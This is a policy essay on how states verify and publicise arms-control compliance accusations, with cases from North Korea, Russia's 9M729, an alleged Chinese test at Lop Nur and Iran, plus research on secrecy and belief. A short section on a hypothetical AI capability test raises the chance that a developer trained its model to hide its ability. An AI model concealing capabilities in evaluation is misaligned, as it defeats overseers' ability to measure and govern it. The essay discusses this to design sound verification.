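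On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused in writing to let inspectors in. The Board added that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, but it did not say that North Korea was building a bomb, or even that it had hidden plutonium. Members could therefore accept the finding without trusting the American pictures, which had only helped to justify the request for access.

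Support still shrank as the consequences grew. *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (Whitaker, 1993) reported that China and Libya voted against the April resolution, which referred the matter to the Security Council, and that Pakistan, India, Syria and Vietnam abstained. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to urge North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 825 (1993)*, 1993). The Independent reported that the text did not mention sanctions, which China opposed. China may have believed much of the evidence but disliked the action it was leading to.

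### The missile Washington would not name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising a suspected Russian breach with Moscow in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 but made almost no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

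The United States told Russia more than it told the public. In its 2017 compliance report, the State Department said it had given Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of missile tests. Russia therefore had a fairly good idea of the evidence, while most other governments had to choose between the US accusation and Russia's denial.

In November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, publicly named the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia replied that it was complying with the treaty. A year later its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, acknowledged that the missile existed and that Russia had tested it, but said it was legal. He accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missile technology, according to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting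 Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018). Naming the missile had narrowed the dispute to how far it could fly, and it is hard to see what secret was still at stake, since Russia already knew which missile the Americans meant.

Days after Ryabkov spoke, the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the alleged breach in the ODNI statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty let Russia test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile elsewhere, such as on ships. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Either test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

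The Diplomat (2018) suggested that this partly explains why the Obama administration had never released a "smoking gun". No single photograph could have proved the breach, because the proof required showing that both launchers had fired the same missile. But Coats explained the evidence in a few sentences without a picture. Revealing that the United States could track individual tests probably did some harm, though Washington had already given Moscow the coordinates of the tests.

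Coats went to Brussels that week to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers announced that the allies strongly supported the American finding and had concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty, according to the UK government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*.

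That was the strongest endorsement of the three cases, but the allies had other reasons to give it. Donald Trump had said in October that he would leave the treaty. Germany and other allies wanted a last attempt at diplomacy, and when the ministers made their declaration, Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*. A government that doubted some details might have signed to secure those 60 days.

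In January 2019 Russia invited journalists and foreign military attachés to see the missile's launcher and container near Moscow. Russian officers gave the range as 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. The United States and its main allies stayed away. They had a good technical reason, because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container, but their absence let Russia claim that its accusers had refused to look. On 1 February NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) repeated the allies' position. The United States left the treaty that August.

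### A small tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT, and was hiding its work by "decoupling", setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) called this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A former senior official told CNN that the US government had declassified the information about the 2020 test.

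Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time alleged, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Alleges 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test, Monitor Says System Detected No Blast*. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's time as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as about 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan had picked up the signal about 450 miles from Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

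Floyd then said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He explained that it can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, that these events were far below that level, and that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. His two statements are compatible, because a station can record a tremor too weak for anyone to identify. But the second could easily look like a retreat from the first, and an organisation in his position would do better to state the limits of its network in its first answer.

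Yeaw gave few details, but they were enough for outsiders to check part of the claim. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18 in its own data. The compression waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which is typical of explosions. But an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

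Decoupling makes the argument harder to settle. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites, the greatest effect on record cut the apparent size of an explosion in a salt dome by a factor of 70, and the expected factor in rock is 20 to 40. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a 300-ton explosion there might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. At a known test site, seismologists who can compare a signal with recordings of past explosions may detect an explosion of a few tons, but detection alone doesn't establish what caused the tremor.

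DiNanno's charge also included the claim that China muffled the explosion, which would explain why there was so little evidence for it. A muffled explosion would produce a weak signal, but so would a small earthquake. An accuser that attributes weak evidence to concealment should say what observation would show the accusation to be wrong.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The complaint about motive had some support. Trump had said the previous October that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno referred to that announcement immediately before accusing China. A US interest in testing would not make the accusation false, but it gave third states reason to ask for more than one station's recording.

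On the day Yeaw spoke, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, reported that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. The German researchers Rombach and Wirth also treated it as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*. Nobody could send inspectors to Lop Nur under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because it has not entered into force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

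The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that the United States had since held quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal and doubts over its compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to the title of Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). If Washington published the recordings, foreign seismologists could compare them with the 2020 signal, which would probably persuade more governments than another speech.

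### Why governments hold back, and what secrecy can buy

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study when governments share such evidence. They describe a government that wants to expose another state's violation but may lose its source if it publishes the evidence. If the government keeps quiet, the violation goes unpunished. An international organisation that can keep secrets can resolve this dilemma, because its staff can study the evidence and act on it without circulating it.

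They tested the idea with new data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warned that the arrangement gives the states with intelligence a subtle form of influence and conflicts with the ideal of an open organisation.

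The argument is plausible, and the North Korean case fits it well, but the evidence has limits. Researchers can count only the disclosures that have become known, and an agency that keeps secrets well will leave fewer traces. Much else changed for the IAEA after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991, including its inspection methods and governments' willingness to support it, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better secrecy. Fewer suspected facilities might mean that states stopped building them, or that they hid them better. Carnegie and Carson put their data in a public archive, so other researchers can test how far the result depends on their choices.

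Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is risky for both the spies and the inspectors but critical to verifying arms control. It also puts member states that don't take part in the sharing at a disadvantage. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's safeguards system without explaining it to the agency's member states. In 2014, when Russia objected to the use of intelligence in inspections, it had reason to be suspicious about whose information was guiding the agency.

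Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that a state may have a reason to stay quiet besides protecting its sources, because exposing a violation can weaken the rule. Other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and some feel threatened enough to cheat as well. On their account, an enforcer has reason to hide what it knows if the violator will not back down and others would probably follow its example. Otherwise, it will publicise the violation. Slides by Carnegie and Carson (2014) list 13 cases in which American intelligence believed that a state had a nuclear weapons programme it had not openly demonstrated. The sample is small and covers only one country's intelligence on one kind of weapon.

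The theory assumes that the accuser wants the rule to survive. That isn't obvious in the Lop Nur case, because the accuser had already announced that it might start testing. Experts told NPR that the accusation itself could help unravel the norm against testing (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Briefing allies or showing everyone

The three accusations differed most in who saw the detailed evidence and in what the rest of the world could check without the accuser's help.

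| Accusation | Who got detailed evidence | What others could check | Response of third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | The whole IAEA board, in closed session | North Korea's written refusals | Demand for access passed without a vote; referral to the Security Council passed with two against and four abstaining |
| Russian missile, 2014–19 | Russia in part, then NATO allies | Very little about its range | NATO endorsed the finding |
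| Chinese test, 2026 | The public got a time, place and magnitude | Seismic recordings | No public confirmation by mid-February |

A government that briefs its allies privately can show them more evidence because it trusts them, and allies with good intelligence services can ask hard questions. But allies also have reasons to agree that have nothing to do with the evidence. If an ally would endorse a true finding 95 times in 100 and a false one 60 times, its endorsement should raise an undecided government's confidence in the finding from 50% to only about 61%. If a country with no ties to the accuser would endorse a true finding 70 times in 100 and a false one 10 times, its endorsement should raise that confidence from 50% to about 88%. Endorsements from ten allies that attended the same briefing add little to the first because they all rest on the same evidence, as when several governments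 relied on one set of Niger letters.

Evidence given to all members also reaches the accused state's friends, so the accuser has to assume that the accused will learn everything in it. The IAEA's pictures revealed little to North Korea, which knew its own buildings, though it did learn how closely American satellites had been watching. The Salisbury report went to every member of the chemical weapons treaty, including Russia, with little apparent harm. Showing evidence to everyone gives more people a chance to find mistakes, but it doesn't make the evidence true, as Colin Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraq showed.

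For most findings, it is better to give all members a short account they can check first, and to keep private briefings for details that would expose a source. Washington's public accusation against Russia was so vague that third states had nothing to check for more than three years, although Washington could have named the missile much earlier. A government that briefs only its allies may get a strong statement from them and very little from anyone else.

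### What A could send to every government

An AI test suits this approach unusually well, because A can describe the result in detail without revealing any of the tasks. A could send every party to the agreement the hash of B's model, the scaffold, the settings, the number of attempts, the margin of error and the score for each kind of task. For example, it might report that the model solved 31 of 50 tasks on web servers, 22 of 40 on password systems and 15 of 30 on industrial controllers, for a total of 68 of 120.

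If B has published the model's weights, a third state could write its own tasks of the same three kinds and run them with A's settings. It would not need A's permission or A's tasks, just as NORSAR did not need American intelligence files to look for a tremor at 9:18. The result might be unclear, as NORSAR's was, but unlike an earthquake, the test can be repeated with more tasks. A state without its own laboratory could wait for a report from one it trusts.

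Governments that want to see more could send cleared experts to a closed session where A shows them some of the tasks and records. A should invite every party, or at least several that are not its allies. In case someone passes the tasks to B, A could show each delegation a different set of ten and later check whether B's next model does suspiciously well on any set. B's own experts could attend too, since A would have to expect most of the tasks to reach B anyway and plan to replace them. A needs to brief its allies privately only on matters such as how it obtained an unpublished model.

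If the weights are secret, the case is closer to the 9M729, because outsiders can't measure the model's ability from a description, just as they couldn't measure the missile's range from its container. A should then use its evidence as the IAEA used the satellite pictures, to justify asking for a joint test. If the agreement obliges B to allow one and B refuses, the other parties can find that B has broken that duty without accepting A's claims about the score. They should word the finding as carefully as the IAEA Board did in 1993, since a refusal alone doesn't show that the model is over the limit.

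A would also have to avoid making a charge that no test result could disprove. If it claimed that B had trained the model to hide its ability, which is possible, a low score in the joint test would not count in B's favour. Before the test, A should state what further training it will use to look for hidden ability and agree to accept the resulting score.

Carnegie and Carson's warning about publicity also applies here. If A announces that B's model is over the limit and B keeps using it, other developers may decide that the limit no longer holds. Before announcing anything, A could notify B and the other parties confidentially and give B a fixed period, such as 60 days, to withdraw the model or ask for a joint test. But most of the evidence submitted this way would come from whichever state has the larger testing programme. If that were the United States, most of the accusations would concern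 Chinese models. To reduce this imbalance, the agreement should let every party submit results on any other party's models, including A's, and require the same details from each.

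## How doubters and the public weigh a finding they cannot check

A can send its settings and scores to every government, but most governments have no laboratory that could repeat the test. Their ministers have to decide how far to believe A. Probability theory gives a rough method, which the following example illustrates with invented figures.

### How far A's word should move a third state

Before A announces anything, a third state thinks there is a 30% chance that B's model is over the limit. It also thinks A is equally likely to be an honest and competent accuser or a biased one. An honest and competent accuser announces a breach 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A biased accuser announces a breach 80% of the time, whether or not there is one.

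If B is in breach, the chance that A accuses it is the average of 90% and 80%, which is 85%. If B is innocent, the chance is the average of 10% and 80%, which is 45%. Out of 1,000 such situations, B would be in breach in 300, and A would accuse it in 255 of them. In the other 700, A would accuse an innocent B 315 times. A's accusation would therefore be true in 255 of 570 cases, so the third state should raise its estimate that B is in breach from 30% to about 45%.

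If the third state thinks there is a 90% chance that A is honest and competent, its confidence that the accusation is true should move to about 69%. If it puts that chance at 20%, its confidence should move only to about 35%. Even complete trust in A would take its confidence no higher than 79%, because honest testers also make mistakes.

The accusation should also lower the third state's opinion of A. In this example a biased accuser announces a breach 80% of the time and an honest one only 34% of the time, so an accusation reduces the chance that A is honest and competent from 50% to about 30%.

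An independent repeat does much more. Suppose a neutral laboratory tests the model with its own tasks and has the same 90% and 10% rates as an honest A:

| Chance that A is honest and competent | Chance of a breach after A's claim | If the laboratory also finds a breach | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 45% | 88% | 8% |
| 90% | 69% | 95% | 20% |

A government that deeply distrusts A would be more confident after the laboratory's confirmation (83%) than one that trusted A completely but had no second test (79%). A would therefore gain more by helping a laboratory than by trying to improve its own reputation. The last column overstates how much a result in B's favour should reduce suspicion, though, because a laboratory with a poor scaffold will miss real breaches. If it caught only 60% of them, such a result would lower the middle figure from 45% to about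 26%, rather than 8%.

A repeat on A's own tasks adds much less. It would reveal that A had miscounted or tested the wrong model, but any hints in the instructions would help the model in every laboratory. Suppose such a repeat confirms 90% of true findings and, because the flaws carry over, 60% of false ones. A confirmation would then raise the probability that the finding is true from 45% to only about 55%.

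Governments also differ in how likely they thought a breach was before the announcement. If one thought it 10% likely and another 60%, and both trusted A at 50%, they could hear the same announcement, reason correctly, and end up at 17% and 74%. Even if they agreed on the odds, they might vote differently because they disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake would be. A government that considers it twice as bad to punish an innocent state as to let a guilty one go should support sanctions only above 67%. If it trusted A at 90%, A's word alone would be just enough for it to support them.

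### When silence should count against the accuser

Economists have argued that anyone with good evidence will show it, so silence amounts to a confession. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure by companies cites early versions of this argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

Suppose an accuser's evidence can have any strength from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and accusers lose nothing by showing it. If every accuser kept its evidence hidden, an audience would rate that evidence at the average, 50. Any accuser with evidence above 50 would therefore do better to show it. The audience would then know that the remaining hidden evidence was all below 50 and would rate it at 25, so accusers with evidence above 25 would do better to show theirs too. This continues until only the accuser with the weakest evidence stays silent.

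This changes when disclosure harms the accuser. Suppose showing the evidence is as bad for the accuser as losing 20 points, because it would have to replace its test or give up a source. An accuser whose evidence is worth exactly 40 then gets 20 points whether it shows the evidence or keeps quiet, since the silent accusers range from 0 to 40 and the audience rates them at their average. Only those above 40 disclose. If the loss is 40 points, only those above 80 disclose, and the audience rates the rest at 40, not far below the overall average. If the loss is 50 or more, nobody discloses, and the audience can infer nothing from silence.

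So a third state should consider separately how much disclosing each item would harm the state that holds it. A can publish its settings and detailed scores with almost no harm to itself, and if it won't, other governments should suspect that those details look bad. Opening some of the tasks would harm A more, so a refusal there should count against it less. Refusing to name an informant should not count against it at all. B can say which scaffolds its engineers tried without harming itself, so its silence would be a bad sign.

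Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could show private information to a receiver or withhold it. In theory, almost every sender would disclose, because receivers would treat withheld information as bad news. In the game, senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when shown nothing, unless they played repeatedly and learned the results. Governments almost never get that kind of feedback, because compliance findings are rare and it can take decades to learn which were true.

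Audiences seem to care why a government keeps something secret. A survey experiment in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* randomly varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. Respondents generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or were more likely to succeed in private, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The experiment was about negotiations, not accusations, but A would probably do well to give its reason for each thing it withholds, provided the reason is true.

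### Secret labels and black boxes

Other experiments suggest that people can find information more convincing because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The second experiment used two real papers from 1995 on whether the United States should stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favored intervening and the National Security Council opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and others that the second had. Most people thought the paper they were told had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned, the three researchers wrote in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New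 York Times. In the third experiment, participants read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more accurate and thought the officials who used it had decided more wisely.

Secrecy had a small effect on how people rated information. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. Participants in the second and third experiments could read the documents, and the label told them only that other people had once been unable to. In a compliance dispute, the accusing state would be asking the public to believe a document they can't read, while the accused state loudly denied what was in it.

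When part of a document is visibly missing, people react in the opposite way. For *Classified or Coverup?* (2021), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues recruited 2,524 people online in 2014 and asked them about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators blamed vapour in a fuel tank, while conspiracy theorists blame a US Navy missile. One group read three official documents supporting the investigators. A second group read the same words with black boxes added over blank space, so the government seemed to be withholding something. A control group read old recipes.

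Of those who read the clean documents, 18% leaned towards the conspiracy theory, against 24% of those who saw them with boxes and 26% of those who read recipes. The last two figures are not statistically different, so the boxes, which hid nothing, cancelled most or all of the documents' benefit. The boxes changed the average belief score by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. People already inclined to believe in conspiracies didn't react more strongly to the boxes than others did.

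In a second study, the researchers added a note from the government saying it had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security. The redacted version still left people more suspicious than the unredacted one, but this time it reduced belief in the conspiracy compared with the control group. The note may have helped, but the two studies ran separately, so they can't show that it did.

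Until July 2016 the US government withheld 28 pages of a congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, allegedly to protect its relations with Saudi Arabia. Nyhan (2016), in *New Monkey Cage*, argued that the secrecy had fuelled claims of a cover-up of Saudi complicity.

The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to, because a secret label suggests that somebody valued the information, while a blacked-out passage shows readers that something is still being kept from them. A's redacted records would be full of such passages. One important difference is that the American government was defending itself over Flight 800, while A would be accusing another state. Readers who distrust the redactions might conclude that A had invented the breach, or that the breach was worse than A admitted.

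### Whom people believe about a cyberattack

The closest survey research to a dispute like the one between A and B is on cyberattacks, where the public can't examine the evidence and has to take somebody's word for who did it. Ryan Shandler and two colleagues asked 2,025 people to choose between pairs of imaginary attacks on the United States, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). In one pair, intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China was responsible for the first and 40% sure that Britain was responsible for the second. The surer the government said it was, the more people supported retaliation.

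*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, the paper on the same experiment, also reports that people were more likely to give allies than rivals the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was uncertain. The calculation above would predict this for people who start out thinking a rival more likely to be guilty. They make a mistake if they count the rivalry twice, once in their starting estimate and again by ignoring how weak the evidence is.

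Voters in state A are therefore unlikely to restrain their government much. They would readily believe the worst of B, and they would support a response less if they heard how wide A's margin of error was, so A's ministers would have a political reason to leave the margin out. Ministers could also publish nothing and let officials speak anonymously. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed. Such leaks might satisfy A's voters, but they would give other governments nothing to check.

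*Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave 2022) tested which messengers Americans believe. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, and both responded much more favourably to a claim about who was behind a cyberattack when independent experts evaluated it than when the intelligence agencies did. This is a good reason for A to let a neutral laboratory announce the result, even if A is mainly concerned with its own voters. The experts in the study came from outside government, so it doesn't show whether people would respond as favourably to an international agency in which governments vote.

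### Where the cases disagree, and what remains untested

Governments have struggled to persuade other countries with secret findings, which suggests that secrecy does not generally make claims more believable. After the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 cyberattack on Sony, security experts doubted the claim until more evidence emerged, some of it from the FBI, as Edwards (2017) describes. When Russia asked the OPCW's council for a joint investigation of the Salisbury poisoning, seventeen members abstained. Eleven days after Washington accused China of a nuclear test, no other government had publicly confirmed the claim.

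The most likely explanation is that the audiences were different. In most of the experiments on secrecy and attribution, participants answered questions about the American government's documents or about attacks on the United States. People may take a secret label as a sign of quality when it comes from their own government, but suspect a trick when it comes from a foreign government with a motive to deceive. Security experts also know what evidence ought to exist and notice when it is missing. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about how Americans might react to a finding by Washington, but much less about how Indonesians or Brazilians would react to it, or how Chinese citizens would react to a finding by Beijing.

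None of these experiments presented a verdict on an AI model, and people might react to one differently. They are used to exams whose questions stay secret until the day, so they may accept a held-out test even if they would distrust a hidden intelligence file. They may also think "68 out of 120" is more exact than it is. Bloch and McManus used three survey experiments to study denials that contradict public evidence, such as Russia's denial in 2014 that its forces were helping separatists in Ukraine. B's denial would instead contradict evidence that the public had never seen, and B might believe it.

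Researchers could test much of this cheaply by showing people the same invented score and varying who announces it (A, a neutral laboratory or an international agency) and how much the announcer discloses (the score alone, the score and settings, or the score, settings and 20 opened tasks). They would need about 720 people for each announcer, or some 2,200 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 18% and 24% in the Flight 800 study. They could use the same people to compare disclosure levels.

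Such a survey would still miss the officials who advise ministers on how to vote, and they may weigh evidence quite differently from the public. They are harder to recruit, but it is possible. For *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recruited 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people without such training to rate pieces of information that varied in source reliability and content credibility.

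## Reaching a finding the accused still rejects: Iran and the IAEA, 2018–2026

When the IAEA Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work in December 2015, much of the case still depended on documents that foreign governments had supplied and Iran called forgeries. Inspectors later collected physical evidence at places Iran had never declared, and in June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran rejected that finding as firmly as it had rejected the documents. The finding received fewer votes than the 2006 resolution to report Iran to the Security Council.

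### The archive and its readers

In early 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files about Iran's former weapons work. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television on 30 April, eight days before Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran called the material fake. The IAEA now holds the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

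Israel also let outsiders read some of the files. In January 2019 a team from Harvard University's Belfer Center examined samples and heard briefings in Tel Aviv. In a report that April, the team treated the files as genuine and concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided to build and test nuclear weapons, and that the project had gone further than outsiders had thought. The files did not settle what Iran had planned after it halted most of the work in late 2003.

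This endorsement has limits because Israel held the files and had invited the readers, who could only sample an archive of that size during a short visit. Governments that supported the nuclear deal also had reason to be wary, because Israel had opposed it.

The archive was more useful to inspectors as a guide to where they could take samples. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly named one place to look, a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran.

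### Uranium at undeclared sites

Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at two more undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. They found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin" (IAEA, 2025) at all three, meaning that people had processed the uranium. At a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly by 2004 that sampling was impossible.

The tip about a site may have come from Iran's worst enemy, but the IAEA's own staff collected the samples. The particles showed that nuclear material, or equipment contaminated with it, had been at places Iran had not declared. They couldn't show what anyone had used it for, so the IAEA combined them with satellite pictures, Iran's statements and information from other governments. It delivered a comprehensive report on 31 May 2025, which the Board had requested six months earlier. Albright and colleagues,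 who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, list its main conclusions:

- At Lavisan-Shian, Iran used natural uranium at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources of a kind used in bombs.
- At Marivan, it carried out explosive tests in 2003, four of them with a full-scale hemispherical system for compressing a bomb's core.
- At Varamin, it ran a pilot plant for converting uranium into other chemical forms.
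- At Turquzabad, it stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018. The IAEA doesn't know where these things are now.
- Some of about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal from a Tehran laboratory is unaccounted for.

The IAEA concluded that the first three places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also reported no credible sign of such a programme today. The inspectors' samples had replaced foreign documents as proof that uranium had been at these sites, but the IAEA still relied partly on other material to explain what the uranium was for. The evidence on Marivan, for example, included photographs of supposed neutron detectors, and Iran said the photographs had come from Israel.

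### Iran's reply

Iran answered within three days in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran called the documents forged and the photographs inauthentic. It did not deny that the particles were there, but it blamed sabotage and said that its security services had recently found new clues.

Sabotage is conceivable, since Iran's nuclear sites have been targets for years, but a saboteur would have had to plant uranium at three places without anyone noticing. The saboteur would also have needed uranium like the Tehran laboratory's, because the IAEA found that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the laboratory. Iran objected that nobody had told it about this match. Six years after the first samples were taken, it offered to supply more information on the alleged saboteurs.

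Iran also gave an innocent history for each site. It said Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, Turquzabad was a district of warehouses for goods such as detergents and scrap, and Marivan had been a mine and a place for defusing old munitions. The IAEA's samples from Varamin showed no trace of sodium sulphate, but Iran replied that this did not prove there had never been any. According to the IAEA, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered or given answers that were not "technically credible".

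Iran's complaints about procedure were stronger. It said that several claims in the report were new to it, including those about uranium gas cylinders at Varamin and the links between the sites. The IAEA says it gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions, but it asked those questions in 2019, so both sides may be right. An accused state should be able to answer a new allegation before it appears in the report that the Board will vote on. The Board voted 12 days after the report.

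Iran also argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015, but the inspectors took their samples years later. Iran's mission in Vienna later called the Board's resolutions an abuse of process and their findings "ultra vires", or beyond the Board's powers, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions*. The claim that the Board exceeded its powers is the weakest of Iran's objections, because Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute provides for findings of non-compliance and for reporting them to the Security Council.

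### What the Board found, and what it had to prove

*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June, contains separate findings that news reports often merge. The Board found in paragraph 3 that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It found in paragraph 4 that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It found in paragraph 5 that Grossi's inability to assure it that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

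To find that Iran had failed to cooperate, the Board needed to show only that the agency had a right to answers and that Iran had not given satisfactory ones. As in North Korea's case in 1993, the Board did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a bomb.

This lower standard has a good justification. The inspected state controls the buildings, records and staff, so if inspectors had to prove diversion, a state could protect itself by destroying the evidence. But the standard can be unfair to an innocent state. If saboteurs had planted the particles, Iran could not have explained them. Failure to explain them would therefore be a poor basis for a finding on its own. The Board also cited cleared sites and explanations that contradicted the agency's results, which are harder to reconcile with innocence.

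Unlike the International Court of Justice in the Bosnian case or the Ombudsperson for the al-Qaida list, the Board did not state a standard of proof, so each member could apply its own.

### The war and the referral

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the vote (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States joined on 22 June. An operation of that size takes far longer than a day to plan, so the vote can hardly have caused it. But the timing let Iran present the finding as preparation for war.

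The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. When the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran declared that agreement void. The IAEA describes these events in a report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

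Israel and the United States attacked again early in 2026. By then the most urgent question was where 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, was. Iran let inspectors visit its undamaged power reactor at Bushehr but kept them out of the bombed sites. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that safe access was "materially impossible" while attacks and threats continued, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

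In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They added that Iran had also sent no information about the material and had not disclosed the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Danger to inspectors can't explain the missing written report, but Iran's fear of further attack might, because a list of the places where it keeps uranium could help an attacker choose targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from ABNA, an Iranian outlet very hostile to the agency, reports Tehran's claim that Washington sees what inspectors learn and could use it to plan strikes.

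On 9 September 2026 the Board asked Grossi to send the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute required this after a finding of non-compliance, but the Board had delayed it since June 2025 to give Iran time, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

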